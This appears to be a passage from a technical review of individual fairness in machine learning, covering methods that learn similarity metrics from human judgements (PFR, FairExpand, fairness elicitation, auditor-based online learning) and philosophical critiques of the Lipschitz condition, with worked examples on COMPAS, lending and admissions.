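| Pair | Gap in citations | Data similarity, X | Fairness link, F | Gap after adjustment |
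|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia and Petra | 5,000 | 0 | 1 | 910 |
| Noah and Quinn | 3,000 | 0 | 1 | 1,090 |
| Noah and Petra | 1,000 | 0.78 | 0 | 3,090 |
| Petra and Quinn | 2,000 | 0.37 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Mia and Noah | 4,000 | 0.02 | 0 | 4,000 |

Everyone's closest peer is now the person in the same half of the other field. The match isn't exact, because the top pair needs an adjustment of 5,000 citations and the bottom pair needs 3,000, but a linear function can only subtract the same amount from both. Lahoti and colleagues describe a non-linear version that could adjust unevenly, but they didn't test it.

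Quantile matching assumes that the same rank in each group means the same merit. If one field attracted much stronger applicants, the links would be wrong, and nothing in the two rankings would show the error. The links also depend on who else applies. If two stronger programming-language researchers joined the four, Petra would fall into the bottom half of her field and PFR would link her with Noah.

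#### Star ratings and risk scores

Lahoti and colleagues tested PFR on two real datasets by training a simple classifier on the representations it produced. They gave the rival methods the same judgements as extra features. They measured consistency as 1 minus the average gap between the predictions for linked pairs.

The task on the Crime and Communities data is to predict which neighbourhoods are violent, with residents' star ratings as the judgements of similarity. Xu and colleagues later used the same task for GFairHint. Ratings were available for about 1,500 of the 1,993 communities. On communities held back from training, consistency was 68% with all the ratings and 59% when only a tenth of the training communities had a rating. None of the other methods improved consistency.

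The gain came with lower predictive performance and less consistency between communities with similar recorded features. In the data, 35% of majority-white communities and 86% of the others are labelled violent, so communities linked because they were rated equally often have different labels. Either the labels or the ratings could be wrong. Lahoti and colleagues warn that residents tend to see their own neighbourhood as safe.

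For the COMPAS dataset of 8,803 defendants, the researchers thought that nobody could compare African-American defendants with others without importing historical bias. They ranked each group separately by an existing commercial risk score and linked defendants in the same quantile, so the experiment involved no new human judgements. PFR's consistency and AUC were about the same as those of the other representation-learning methods, but its error rates and positive prediction rates were much closer to equal across the two groups.

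The method almost guarantees equal rates of positive predictions across the two groups, since each quantile contains the same share of both. In the data, 55% of African-American defendants and 41% of the others were rearrested. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that the links treat people in the same quantile as similar "irrespective of their true risk". This is reasonable if the difference in rearrests comes from unequal policing, but it hides any real difference in risk.

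### Filling in missing judgements

A few similarity judgements may be enough for a small dataset, but in a large network most people would have no known similarity to anyone. FairExpand, by Salganik and colleagues, tries to extend a few known similarities to everyone else. It first trains a graph neural network with a loss that combines the prediction task with InFoRM's bias, calculated over the known pairs only. A second network then uses the results to predict which other pairs are similar, and FairExpand adds some of these to the similarity matrix. The experiments repeated this cycle 15 times.

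A zero in the matrix can mean either that two people are dissimilar or that nobody has compared them, so FairExpand treats pairs without a link as unlabelled. When links are scarce, the second network tends to choose people who already have one. To reach people without links, FairExpand picks a fixed share of the new links at random.

Salganik and colleagues tested the method on six networks. They measured fairness by InFoRM's bias, where lower is better, and classification by F1, where 1 is perfect. The balance score gives 70% weight to the share of the ordinary network's F1 that a method keeps and 30% to the share of that network's bias that the method removes. InFoRM is equivalent to the first phase alone.

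| Network | Ordinary GCN: F1, bias | InFoRM: F1, bias | FairExpand: F1, bias | Balance: InFoRM, FairExpand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor | 0.92, 32,624 | 0.88, 8,021 | 0.78, 2,780 | 0.81, 0.84 |
| Amazon | 0.93, 62,277 | 0.85, 8,982 | 0.81, 5,712 | 0.69, 0.73 |
| Flickr | 0.51, 10,506 | 0.38, 906 | 0.42, 41 | 0.79, 0.88 |
| Pubmed | 0.87, 2,094 | 0.86, 1,526 | 0.86, 1,425 | 0.71, 0.75 |
| Cora | 0.86, 360 | 0.85, 239 | 0.85, 261 | 0.72, 0.73 |
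| Citeseer | 0.76, 111 | 0.75, 126 | 0.76, 77 | 0.70, 0.78 |

FairExpand had the best reported balance score on every network except Flickr, where PFR was ahead by 0.01. However, some of these scores don't match the average F1 and bias figures reported beside them. When the balance is recalculated from those averages, InFoRM scores slightly higher than FairExpand on Coauthor (0.90 to 0.87), Amazon (0.90 to 0.88) and Cora (0.79 to 0.77). Averaging over separate runs could explain small discrepancies, but it is unlikely to explain why FairExpand's score on Amazon is reported as 0.73 and recalculated as 0.88. FairExpand's clearest advantage over InFoRM is on Flickr and Citeseer.

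On Coauthor, adding only the most probable links cut the bias to 5,141 with an F1 of 0.82, while including random links as well cut it to 2,780 with an F1 of 0.78. Salganik and colleagues attribute the larger reduction to the links' wider reach, since more than 40% of the people in the final matrix had no link at the start. But a random link trains the model to treat two arbitrary people alike. Enough random links will pull everyone's outputs together, which lowers the bias whether or not the model has learned who is similar.

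The bias also depends on the scale of the outputs. If the outputs are raw scores, multiplying all of them by 0.29 would reduce the bias on Coauthor as much as FairExpand did, without changing anyone's predicted category.

The known similarities in these experiments came from a proxy distance and a numerical cut-off, not from experts. Salganik and colleagues simulated expert judgements by calculating the cosine similarity of features, discarding every pair below a threshold and sampling from the rest.

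### Judgements as training constraints

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, put people's judgements straight into training, without learning a new representation first. They show someone a pair of people, A and B, and offer four answers:

- A and B must get the same treatment.
- A must be treated at least as well as B.
- B must be treated at least as well as A.
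- The decision-maker may treat them differently.

The second and third answers say something that a distance can't, because a distance is the same in both directions.

Training looks for the most accurate decision rule that respects the judges' answers, with two allowances. The first, γ, is how large the gap between two people's chances can be before it counts as a violation. The second, η, limits the average excess over γ, with each pair weighted by the share of judges who asked for the constraint. Suppose half of a panel says that a bank should treat Ana at least as well as Ben, but the bank gives Ana a 50% chance of approval and Ben 80%. With γ = 0.1, the excess is 20 points, which counts as 10 in the average because only half the panel asked for the constraint.

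Jung and colleagues prove that their algorithm gets close to the best possible rule if it can use a program that solves ordinary classification problems. With enough people and enough judged pairs, the average excess on new pairs will also be close to the average in training. The judgements don't have to obey the triangle inequality, and judges may contradict one another. The guarantee for new pairs covers only the average, so it doesn't protect any particular pair.

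Yes-or-no answers also don't show how similar two applicants are. Suppose a judge says that every neighbouring pair in a long line of applicants deserves the same treatment. Setting γ and η to 0 then gives everyone in the line the same chance of approval. A larger γ allows the same gap between every two neighbours, because the judge can't say that some pairs differ more than others.

#### The students' constraints

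Jung and colleagues showed 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of COMPAS defendants each and asked only whether the two defendants in a pair should get equal predictions. The students saw the defendants' criminal records, age, sex and race, but not who had reoffended. Their answers gave 1,432 constraints, about 33 per student.

Some students' constraints raised the model's error much more than others'. With no constraints, the model was wrong about 32% of the time, while the most demanding sets raised this to about 50%, no better than guessing. The number of constraints explained part of the variation, with a correlation of 0.69 at γ = 0.3. But among students who set about 16 constraints, error rates differed by nearly 8 percentage points, so the choice of pairs also mattered.

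When the researchers pooled all 1,432 constraints, the model could keep its lowest error rate with an average violation of about 25%. They take this to mean that roughly a quarter of the constraints cause all the difficulty. The result is less encouraging than it sounds, because a model that sorts people into two categories of similar size gives about half of all random pairs the same prediction anyway.

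The study shows that people can answer such questions and that the algorithm can use the answers. It doesn't test whether the fairness holds for new defendants, since all the results are for the training data. Jung and colleagues also point out that the students had no stake in the decisions.

### Learning from a regulator's objections

Judges can also assess fairness after seeing a decision. Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, imagine a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but cannot define the metric. In each round, a lender considers k applicants, sets the probability of choosing each one, and observes the chosen applicant's outcome. The regulator then identifies every pair of applicants whose probabilities differ by more than the distance between the two people, without saying by how much.

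The lender keeps an estimate of each distance and sets the probabilities with the highest expected return within those limits. Suppose it estimates that Ana and Ben are 0.20 apart and gives them chances of 40% and 20%. If the regulator objects, the estimate was too high. If the regulator doesn't object, the true distance is at least 0.20. The lender can then lower or raise its estimate accordingly. If it had set the two probabilities closer together, the lack of an objection wouldn't have shown whether the estimate was too high.

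The applicants change every round, so the lender must apply what it learns about one pair to others. It can do this because Gillen and colleagues assume a Mahalanobis distance, whose square is a weighted sum of the matrix entries. The lender can calculate the weights from the applicants' features.

Unlike triplet answers, these objections reveal the scale of d, because each one compares d with a difference in chances. L is therefore 1 from the start. The difficulty shifts to the regulator, who has to notice that a 6-point gap is unfair when a 5-point gap would be acceptable.

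With m features, the number of violations larger than ε grows at most in proportion to

k² m² log(m/ε),

ignoring constants and the size of the matrix. With ε fixed, it doesn't grow with the number of rounds, T. Regret, which is the return the lender loses compared with the best fair rule, grows roughly with m√T. These are strong results over a long enough period, but with 10 applicants per round and 20 features, k²m² is already 40,000. The guarantee would mean little to a lender that makes only a few thousand decisions.

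The proof also requires that returns be, on average, a linear function of the features, and that the regulator catch every violation and never err. The method compares people only within a round, so the lender may treat Ana on Monday very differently from Ben on Tuesday. Gillen and colleagues did not test the method with human regulators.

#### Weaker assumptions and panels

Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2020), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, require much less of the regulator, whom they call the auditor. The auditor only has to name one unfair pair, if there is one. The underlying distance can be any symmetric, non-negative function, and it can change between rounds. The auditor objects only when the gap between two people's predictions exceeds the distance between them by more than a tolerance, α.

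The number of rounds with a violation now grows roughly with √T, where T is the total number of rounds. If the applicants are random draws from one population, the average of all the rules used so far is also approximately fair to new pairs. The share of pairs that exceed their limit by more than T^(−1/4) is on the order of T^(−1/4). After 10,000 rounds, this share and the excess are both about 10%, ignoring constants. Reducing both to 1% would take 100 million rounds, each with an auditor's review.

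*Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (Bechavod and Roth, 2022) replaces the auditor with a panel whose members may disagree. It also handles one-sided feedback, as when a bank sees repayments only from the applicants it approves. When the panel names a pair, the learning algorithm adds a multiple of that pair's gap to its loss, which pushes later rules to narrow the gap.

A pair counts as a violation when at least a fixed share of the auditors on the panel object to it. Suppose three auditors have implicit distances of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30 between Ana and Ben, and α is 0.02.

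| Objections needed | Largest gap the bank may leave |
|---|---|
| One of three | 7 points |
| Two of three | 12 points |
| All three | 32 points |

The auditors' opinions are the same in every row, so changing the voting rule alone makes the limit more than four times looser. Bechavod and Roth point out that a bank can collect the objections once and then compare voting rules, which at least makes the choice of rule visible.

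*Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) extends the result to any voting rule in which extra objections can never cancel a violation. Over T rounds, the number of violations grows with T^(3/4) when the bank sees every applicant's true outcome, and with T^(5/6) when it sees only those of approved applicants. For 10,000 rounds, that is about 1,000 and 2,150, again ignoring constants. The algorithm is also much faster than earlier ones, which had to solve T optimisation problems in every round. Neither this paper nor Bechavod and Roth's includes experiments, so the evidence for using a panel is still only mathematical.

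### How large a gap is unfair?

Jung and colleagues' γ and the auditor's α are both numbers on the outcome scale, and someone has to choose them. Shah treats this choice as separate from deciding who is similar to whom. In one study of COMPAS defendants, annotators judged whether pairs were similar. In another, 60 people saw pairs that counted as similar under a metric fitted to those judgements. They also saw each defendant's risk score and said whether the gap between the two scores was acceptable.

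The typical gap at which respondents were evenly split was 3.9 percentage points among Black respondents and 6.3 among white respondents. The sample is too small to establish a difference between the two groups, but the responses do show that people who accept two defendants as similar must still decide how far apart their scores may be.

The tolerance has a large effect on the number of violations. Shah trained one model to allow gaps of up to 10 points for pairs at the boundary of similarity, and another to meet the respondents' limits. The first violated those limits for 22% of pairs and the second for 3.4%. Accuracy fell only from 68.1% to 67.2%.

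A developer can also meet a limit on score gaps without changing any decision. Shah moved every score from the first model nine tenths of the way towards 50%. Scores of 70% and 40% become 52% and 49%, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 3. No violations remained, and accuracy stayed at 68.1% because everyone was still on the same side of 50%. The scores had become worse estimates of risk, but a court with a 50% cut-off would still label the defendant at 52% high-risk and the one at 49% low-risk. A limit on score gaps protects similar people only if their treatment changes gradually with the score, as it does when the score is their chance of being selected in a random draw.

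## Whether people can supply a common scale, and whether it would be enough

Methods that learn from people's judgements assume that those judgements reflect a consistent scale. Ilvento, for example, assumes an arbiter who never changes her mind and agrees with every other arbiter. Real people may change their minds and disagree with each other. Even if they did share a consistent scale, a bank could follow it exactly and still treat applicants badly.

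### Twenty former jurors

Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, looked for a common scale in ordinary people's judgements. They recruited 29 Americans online who said they had served on a jury, and kept the answers of the 20 who passed attention checks and took at least 45 minutes. For each of the same 200 defendants, participants rated how likely the person was to commit another crime within two years, then said whether the person should get bail and how confident they were in that answer.

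| Participant's rating of the risk | Average share granted bail | Strictest participant | Most lenient participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely to reoffend | 99.6% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Unlikely | 96.6% | 77.9% | 100% |
| Neither likely nor unlikely | 84.7% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Likely | 43.1% | 0% | 95.6% |
| Extremely likely | 18.9% | 0% | 76.5% |

Participants agreed about the defendants they considered safest but not about the others. Some refused bail to everyone they rated extremely likely to reoffend, while one participant granted bail to 76.5% of the defendants they gave that rating.

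The participants may have meant different things by "extremely likely", and so had no common scale of risk. Or they may have agreed about the risk but disagreed about how much risk justifies detention. In that case they could share a similarity metric, d, and still disagree about how much difference in treatment a given distance permits, which L determines. The bail figures fit both explanations, but the confidence ratings suggest that people use rating scales differently. One participant's bail decisions matched what the defendant later did in 83% of the cases they felt confident about and 59% of the rest. For another, the figures were 58% and 62%.

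#### How much the learned metrics improved

Wang and colleagues inferred which defendants were similar from the risk ratings, rather than asking anyone. A defendant rated 2 therefore counts as closer to one rated 3 than to one rated 5. They did this because many organisations already have records of past ratings, while someone would have to collect comparisons from scratch.

Three existing methods each learned a Mahalanobis distance from 140 defendants and were tested on the other 60, over ten random splits. The first method pulls defendants with the same rating together and keeps others out of their neighbourhood. The second pushes pairs with different ratings apart while keeping pairs with equal ratings close. The third learns from triplets of defendants.

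The learned metrics predicted a defendant's rating by participants from the five nearest neighbours only slightly better than Euclidean distance did. Wang and colleagues report a significant improvement on triplets. They give exact error rates for a separate test that involved no human judgements, in which the metric had to reproduce the order of the COMPAS tool's scores, which run from 1 to 10. The table shows the share of triplets each metric got wrong, using the better of two learned versions.

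| Scores of the two people compared differ by more than | Euclidean distance | Learned metric | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 ± 0.037 | 0.38 ± 0.035 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.40 ± 0.027 | 0.37 ± 0.037 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.35 ± 0.031 | 0.30 ± 0.034 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.31 ± 0.033 | 0.29 ± 0.060 | 0.02 |

Wang and colleagues write that the learned metrics won "by a large margin", but the numbers don't support this. The gap is larger than the error bars only in the third row, and there the two ranges still overlap slightly. If the bars show the standard deviation over ten splits, the average difference in that row is probably real, but the paper doesn't specify what they show. The learned metric still got at least 29% of triplets wrong, compared with 50% for guessing.

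The study also provides little evidence about fairness. Participants earned 10 cents for each bail decision that matched the defendant's later behaviour and lost 10 cents for each that didn't, so they had a reason to predict reoffending instead of considering who deserved similar treatment. And a triplet test checks only the order of distances, not their scale.

Nguyen and colleagues and Shah later asked about fairness more directly, and Shah's question about acceptable gaps between scores does give information about scale.

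### Comparing and measuring

Ilvento prefers triplet queries because people find it hard to give numbers. Wang and colleagues make a similar claim, that relative judgements are easier than absolute ones, and cite a psychology paper, *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005). It reviews experiments on identifying simple stimuli such as tones. People can often tell neighbouring tones apart perfectly, yet make many mistakes when they hear one tone and have to give its number in the series. Spreading the tones out hardly helps. In one experiment, widening the range from 420–563 hertz to 363–652 hertz had almost no effect on accuracy.

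People's answers also shift towards the previous tone. To explain this, Stewart and colleagues propose that people judge each tone by how it differs from the last one, without remembering absolute magnitudes. If arbiters judge distances in the same way, the number an arbiter gives for the distance between Ana and Ben may depend on which pair she saw before them.

However, a triplet query requires the arbiter to compare two differences, not just tell two things apart. Guest, Adelman and Kent, in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, found that people are bad at judging the size of a difference. Sixteen students saw lines of eight lengths, one at a time, and said how many sizes separated each line from the one before. They were right only 35% of the time when the length had not changed, and did no better than chance on large jumps. In a separate experiment, other students were much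 more accurate at naming each length by number.

Guest and colleagues think the students struggled to remember the previous line, which wouldn't be a difficulty for an arbiter with two applications in front of her. Their result matters most for real-valued queries, where the arbiter also has to state the size of a difference. Neither paper tested triplet queries, and people vary in many respects, not just one as tones and lines do. The psychological evidence is therefore a better reason to avoid asking arbiters for numbers than to trust their answers to triplet queries.

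### Bias that averaging can't remove

Fleisher (2021) warns in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* that a metric learned from people may inherit biases they don't know they have. Combining many arbiters' answers reduces random errors but not errors that all the arbiters share.

Suppose two applicants from different ethnic groups are truly 0.05 apart. Each arbiter overestimates the distance by 0.10 because of a shared bias, and also makes a random error of about 0.20. Averaging 100 arbiters shrinks the random error to about 0.02, but the estimate is still centred on 0.15, and adding more arbiters won't change that. With L = 1, the bank may then treat the two applicants 15 percentage points apart instead of 5.

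Fleisher relies on decades of research on human judgement in general, not on experiments with similarity queries, so it is unknown how much bias affects the answers to those queries. Bias can affect rankings as well as metrics, and Fleisher notes that Bechavod and colleagues' auditors, who object to decisions directly, could be biased too. Fleisher also recommends checking group statistics, because a bias that nobody notices in any single pair may be obvious in the averages.

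### Values without a common unit

People may be unable to report some distances because those distances don't exist. Fleisher describes an admissions committee choosing between Bridget and Claire, who have the same grades and the same score of 1300 on the SAT, an American admissions test. Bridget has volunteered for charity, and Claire has won science competitions. The committee can't decide. Claire then retakes the test and gets 1320. This makes her a stronger applicant, but the committee could reasonably remain undecided. Philosophers call values incommensurable when there is no common unit for trading one off against another.

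Fleisher argues that no metric can represent the case. Let Alice be the ideal applicant, so that better applicants are closer to her. Fleisher treats two applicants as equally far from Alice if the committee can't choose between them:

d(Alice, Bridget) = d(Alice, Claire with 1300)

d(Alice, Bridget) = d(Alice, Claire with 1320)

d(Alice, Claire with 1320) < d(Alice, Claire with 1300).

No numbers satisfy all three lines.

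The weak step is treating indecision as equality. If Bridget and Claire had been exactly equal, 20 extra points would have settled the choice, so the example implies that they weren't. The Lipschitz condition also only needs a metric that limits how differently the committee may treat people, not one that represents its preferences. The metric could put Bridget 0.05 from Claire with either score, and the two versions of Claire 0.01 apart. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality and, with L = 1, keep Bridget's and Claire's chances within 5 percentage points of each other, which is a sensible way to handle a hard choice.

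The objection still holds in a weaker form, because the committee's values don't make 0.05 more accurate than 0.03 or 0.10, so the committee would have to choose the number instead of discovering it.

A complete ranking has a similar problem. If Bridget ties with Claire at both 1300 and 1320, then Claire at 1300 must tie with Claire at 1320, although one is clearly better. A partial ranking can avoid this by putting the stronger Claire above the weaker one and leaving Bridget uncompared with both. Fleisher considers a partial ranking, but expects it to tie all three and to constrain treatment less than a metric would. It does not show how large the differences are. Yes-or-no judgements can also leave hard cases open, since Jung and colleagues let people answer that the decision-maker may treat a pair differently.

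### What agreement can settle

One reply to Fleisher is that a metric only has to encode what people agree on, which is in line with Dwork et al. and Mukherjee et al.

Fleisher answers that agreement about similarity already includes agreement about fairness. Suppose one university favours white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed, while another adds points to Black applicants' test scores to make up for unequal access to test preparation. Each university can find a metric under which its decisions satisfy the Lipschitz condition. Only a moral judgement distinguishes the two, so the condition can't serve as a definition of fairness. Fleisher accepts that the condition could still be useful once people have made enough moral judgements. They could combine those judgements in a metric and use the condition to find decisions that conflict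 with them. That would be enough for a regulator, who needs to check decisions more than to define fairness.

Partial agreement is hard to use because a metric needs a distance for every pair. If a disputed pair gets a very large distance, the metric gives them no direct protection. If it gets a default, such as the original feature weights that FACE leaves in place, that default determines the disputed distance. A chain of small agreed distances also limits the gap between the people at its two ends, even if people disagree about how similar those two are.

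In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, Eva (2024) rejects the idea that a computer could supply the rest of the metric. Suppose a second program finds the characteristics that best predict repayment, and the bank bases d on those. Someone then has to ensure that the second program is fair. Applying the Lipschitz condition to it would require another metric, and so on without end. Applying some other test raises the question of why the bank didn't use that test from the start. Equally accurate programs may also rely on different characteristics and so produce different distances.

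These objections to building a metric automatically are strong, but they are weaker if people review the result, because the review ends the regress. Eva doubts that people could choose between the candidate metrics in a principled way, and repeats Fleisher's warning about bias. A bank could satisfy all the candidate metrics at once, but Shah shows that this can require much larger changes to people's scores.

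### Similar treatment that is still bad

Fleisher gives two cases in which people would still have grounds for complaint even if everyone accepted a perfectly calibrated metric and the Lipschitz condition held. In Universal Rejection, a college turns down every applicant. In High Risk, the designers of a program that predicts reoffending add the same amount to everyone's score. Two defendants at 35% and 38% might move to 55% and 58%. They are still 3 points apart, but a court that detains everyone above 50% now detains both.

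Dwork and colleagues pair the condition with a loss function, which should rule out both cases if it measures accuracy. But the loss function represents the decision-maker's aims, and a court that worries only about releasing someone who reoffends might accept High Risk.

Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) offer a different defence of the condition in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* They argue that fairness is always comparative, so a decision about one person, with nobody to compare them to, can be wrong but not unfair. On this view, a college that rejects everyone makes many mistakes without treating anyone unfairly. Fleisher considers a similar defence and rejects it, because a capable applicant would naturally call the rejection unfair, and a guarantee of fairness is worth less if "fairness" doesn't cover such cases. The dispute is partly about what "fairness" means,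 but on either view applicants need some protection besides the Lipschitz condition.

### Squeezing and folding the scores

*Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (Räz, 2023) describes changes to people's scores that are subtler than rejecting everyone and, unlike it, can single out a group. None of these changes widens the gap between any two people's scores, so if the original scores satisfied the Lipschitz condition, the new ones do too.

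A local contraction gives everyone within a chosen range the same score. In the version below, that score is the lowest in the range, and everyone above the range moves down by the range's width so that no gap grows. A folding map reverses the order of scores within the range and moves everyone above it down by twice the range's width. The table shows both maps applied to the range from 0.50 to 0.60.

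| Original score | After contraction | After folding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

After folding, the applicant who had 0.58 is behind the one who had 0.45.

These changes hurt a group concentrated in the range. Suppose 60% of group A and 20% of group B score in the range, spread evenly, and another 20% of each group scores above it. Contraction lowers group A's average score by 5 points and group B's by 3. Folding lowers them by 10 and 6.

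If both groups have similar score distributions, a manipulator can't use the method to hurt one without hurting the other about equally. The manipulator also has to accept some harm to group B and less accurate scores. Räz suggests that contractions could happen innocently, for example when someone sorts scores into risk bands. But ordinary bands create jumps at their edges, so two people on either side of an edge may end up further apart than before. A contraction avoids this only because everyone above the range moves down as well. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) raises a related concern that, even without manipulation, enforcing consistency equally on everyone may restrict predictions for some subgroups more than others.

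Contraction and folding are possible because the Lipschitz condition sets a maximum gap but no minimum. Eva describes an inverse condition, under which D must be at least d. With L = 1, the two conditions together require D to equal d for every pair, which rules out both of Räz's changes. But a single probability usually can't satisfy both conditions. For example, if three applicants are each 0.30 from the other two, their chances of approval can't all be 30 points apart. Even this strict rule would allow High Risk and a complete reversal, in which everyone moves to the other side of the cut-off for approval, as far from it as before, because neither changes the gap between any two people.

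Räz also shows that the Lipschitz condition can fail to rule out anything if an interested party chooses the metric. Suppose no two people have the same record, and d is 1 for every pair of people. Every decision rule then satisfies the condition, because total variation distance never exceeds 1. No calibrated metric would look like this, so the example doesn't count against the condition itself, but it supports Dwork and colleagues' view that the metric should come from outside the company.

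In an earlier version of the paper, Räz (2022) doubted that distance is what matters for fairness and proposed an ideal that doesn't use it. Someone would weigh everything relevant and directly specify the right chances for each person. This leaves no room for manipulation, but anyone who could do it would not need the Lipschitz condition. Räz acknowledges that they would have to start again with each new applicant.

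### Comparing groups instead

Eva's solution is to compare groups instead of individuals. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the trait that a program predicts, such as defaulting on a loan. Base rate tracking requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their base rates. If 10% of group A and 20% of group B default, their average scores must be 10 points apart. Half of this rule is a Lipschitz condition for groups, in which the difference in average scores (D) must not exceed the difference in base rates (d).

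Base rates can be calculated from data, so nobody has to judge how similar two people are. Eva considers this a decisive advantage. But someone still has to choose which outcome to count, and recorded outcomes such as arrests may reflect unequal policing. Eva also leaves open whether to compare base rates by their difference or their ratio, so the group version has a problem of scale too. For example, average scores of 30% and 40% match base rates of 10% and 20% by difference, since both gaps are 10 points, but not by ratio, since 40% is 1.33 times 30% while 20% is twice 10%. Both averages are also 20 points too high, so a uniform increase like the one in High Risk would pass if differences were compared.

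Averages also hide what happens to individuals. Suppose a lender swaps the scores of a well-qualified and a poorly qualified applicant from the same group. The group's average stays the same, so base rate tracking doesn't detect the swap, but the Lipschitz condition does if the well-qualified applicant is close to others who kept their good scores. Eva replies that this advantage is of no use until someone supplies a metric, and that other group measures, such as error rates, would reveal the problem in realistic cases.

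That works for a widespread practice but not for a single victim, whom individual fairness is supposed to protect. In a group of 1,000, one swap changes at most two decisions, so the error rate rises by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

### Who was harmed?

Suppose a rejected applicant finds that a friend with lower grades got into the same university. Ben-David and colleagues hold that these two people are enough to prove the decisions unfair, and they consider such small sets of evidence the distinguishing mark of individual fairness. A breach of the Lipschitz condition also involves just two people, but it shows only that their outcomes are too far apart, not which of them was mistreated. Ben-David and colleagues argue that a fairness rule should identify the mistreated person, because appeals and lawsuits depend on who was harmed. They find that the fairness graph used by Lahoti and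 colleagues doesn't identify that person either.

For loans, it seems easy to tell which of two applicants is harmed. Every applicant wants a higher chance of approval, so it is the one with the lower chance. But identifying that applicant doesn't guarantee a remedy, because the bank can comply by lowering the other applicant's chance.

Distance also doesn't show which of two people is better qualified. Suppose Ben is slightly better qualified than Ana and they are 0.05 apart. With L = 1, the bank may give Ana a 55% chance and Ben 50%. This favors the weaker applicant but satisfies the condition, and a more accurate metric wouldn't prevent it. Preventing it requires ranking applicants by merit as well as measuring the distance between them. Ben-David and colleagues include a rule called meritocratic fairness in their framework, which forbids preferring a less qualified person to a more qualified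 one. Fleisher objects that past injustice affects who becomes well qualified, so a rule based on merit can reproduce that injustice.

People may also disagree about which outcome is better. Kim, Korolova and colleagues show in *Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019) that similar treatment can then give people outcomes they like less. Suppose one of two similar patients wants surgery and the other wants tablets. A hospital that gives both what they want breaks the Lipschitz condition, although neither would complain. If it gives them the same chance of surgery, at least one of them has at least a 50% chance of getting the treatment they don't want. Ben-David and colleagues' framework can handle this case because it allows each person their own order of preference.

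### Which changes other methods would detect

Similarity rankings and yes-or-no judgements respond differently to these changes. The table applies when the original scores satisfy each rule, the rankings are based on the gaps between people's scores, and judges have compared the people affected.

| Change to the scores | Lipschitz condition | Similarity rankings | "Treat A and B the same" | "Treat A at least as well as B" |
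|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the same score | Allowed | Detected | Allowed | Allowed |
| Everyone's score rises equally | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Local contraction | Allowed | Detected | Allowed | Allowed |
| Folding | Allowed | Detected | Allowed | Detected |
| Complete reversal | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Detected |

Rankings detect a contraction because it creates ties between people who should be at different distances, but rankings can still allow two nearly identical applicants to be 40 points apart. Of the judgements considered here, only those about who deserves at least as good an outcome detect a complete reversal, because only they specify which person should do at least as well as the other. None of the four rules detects an equal rise in everyone's score. An auditor would have to compare the scores with what people went on to do to find that.
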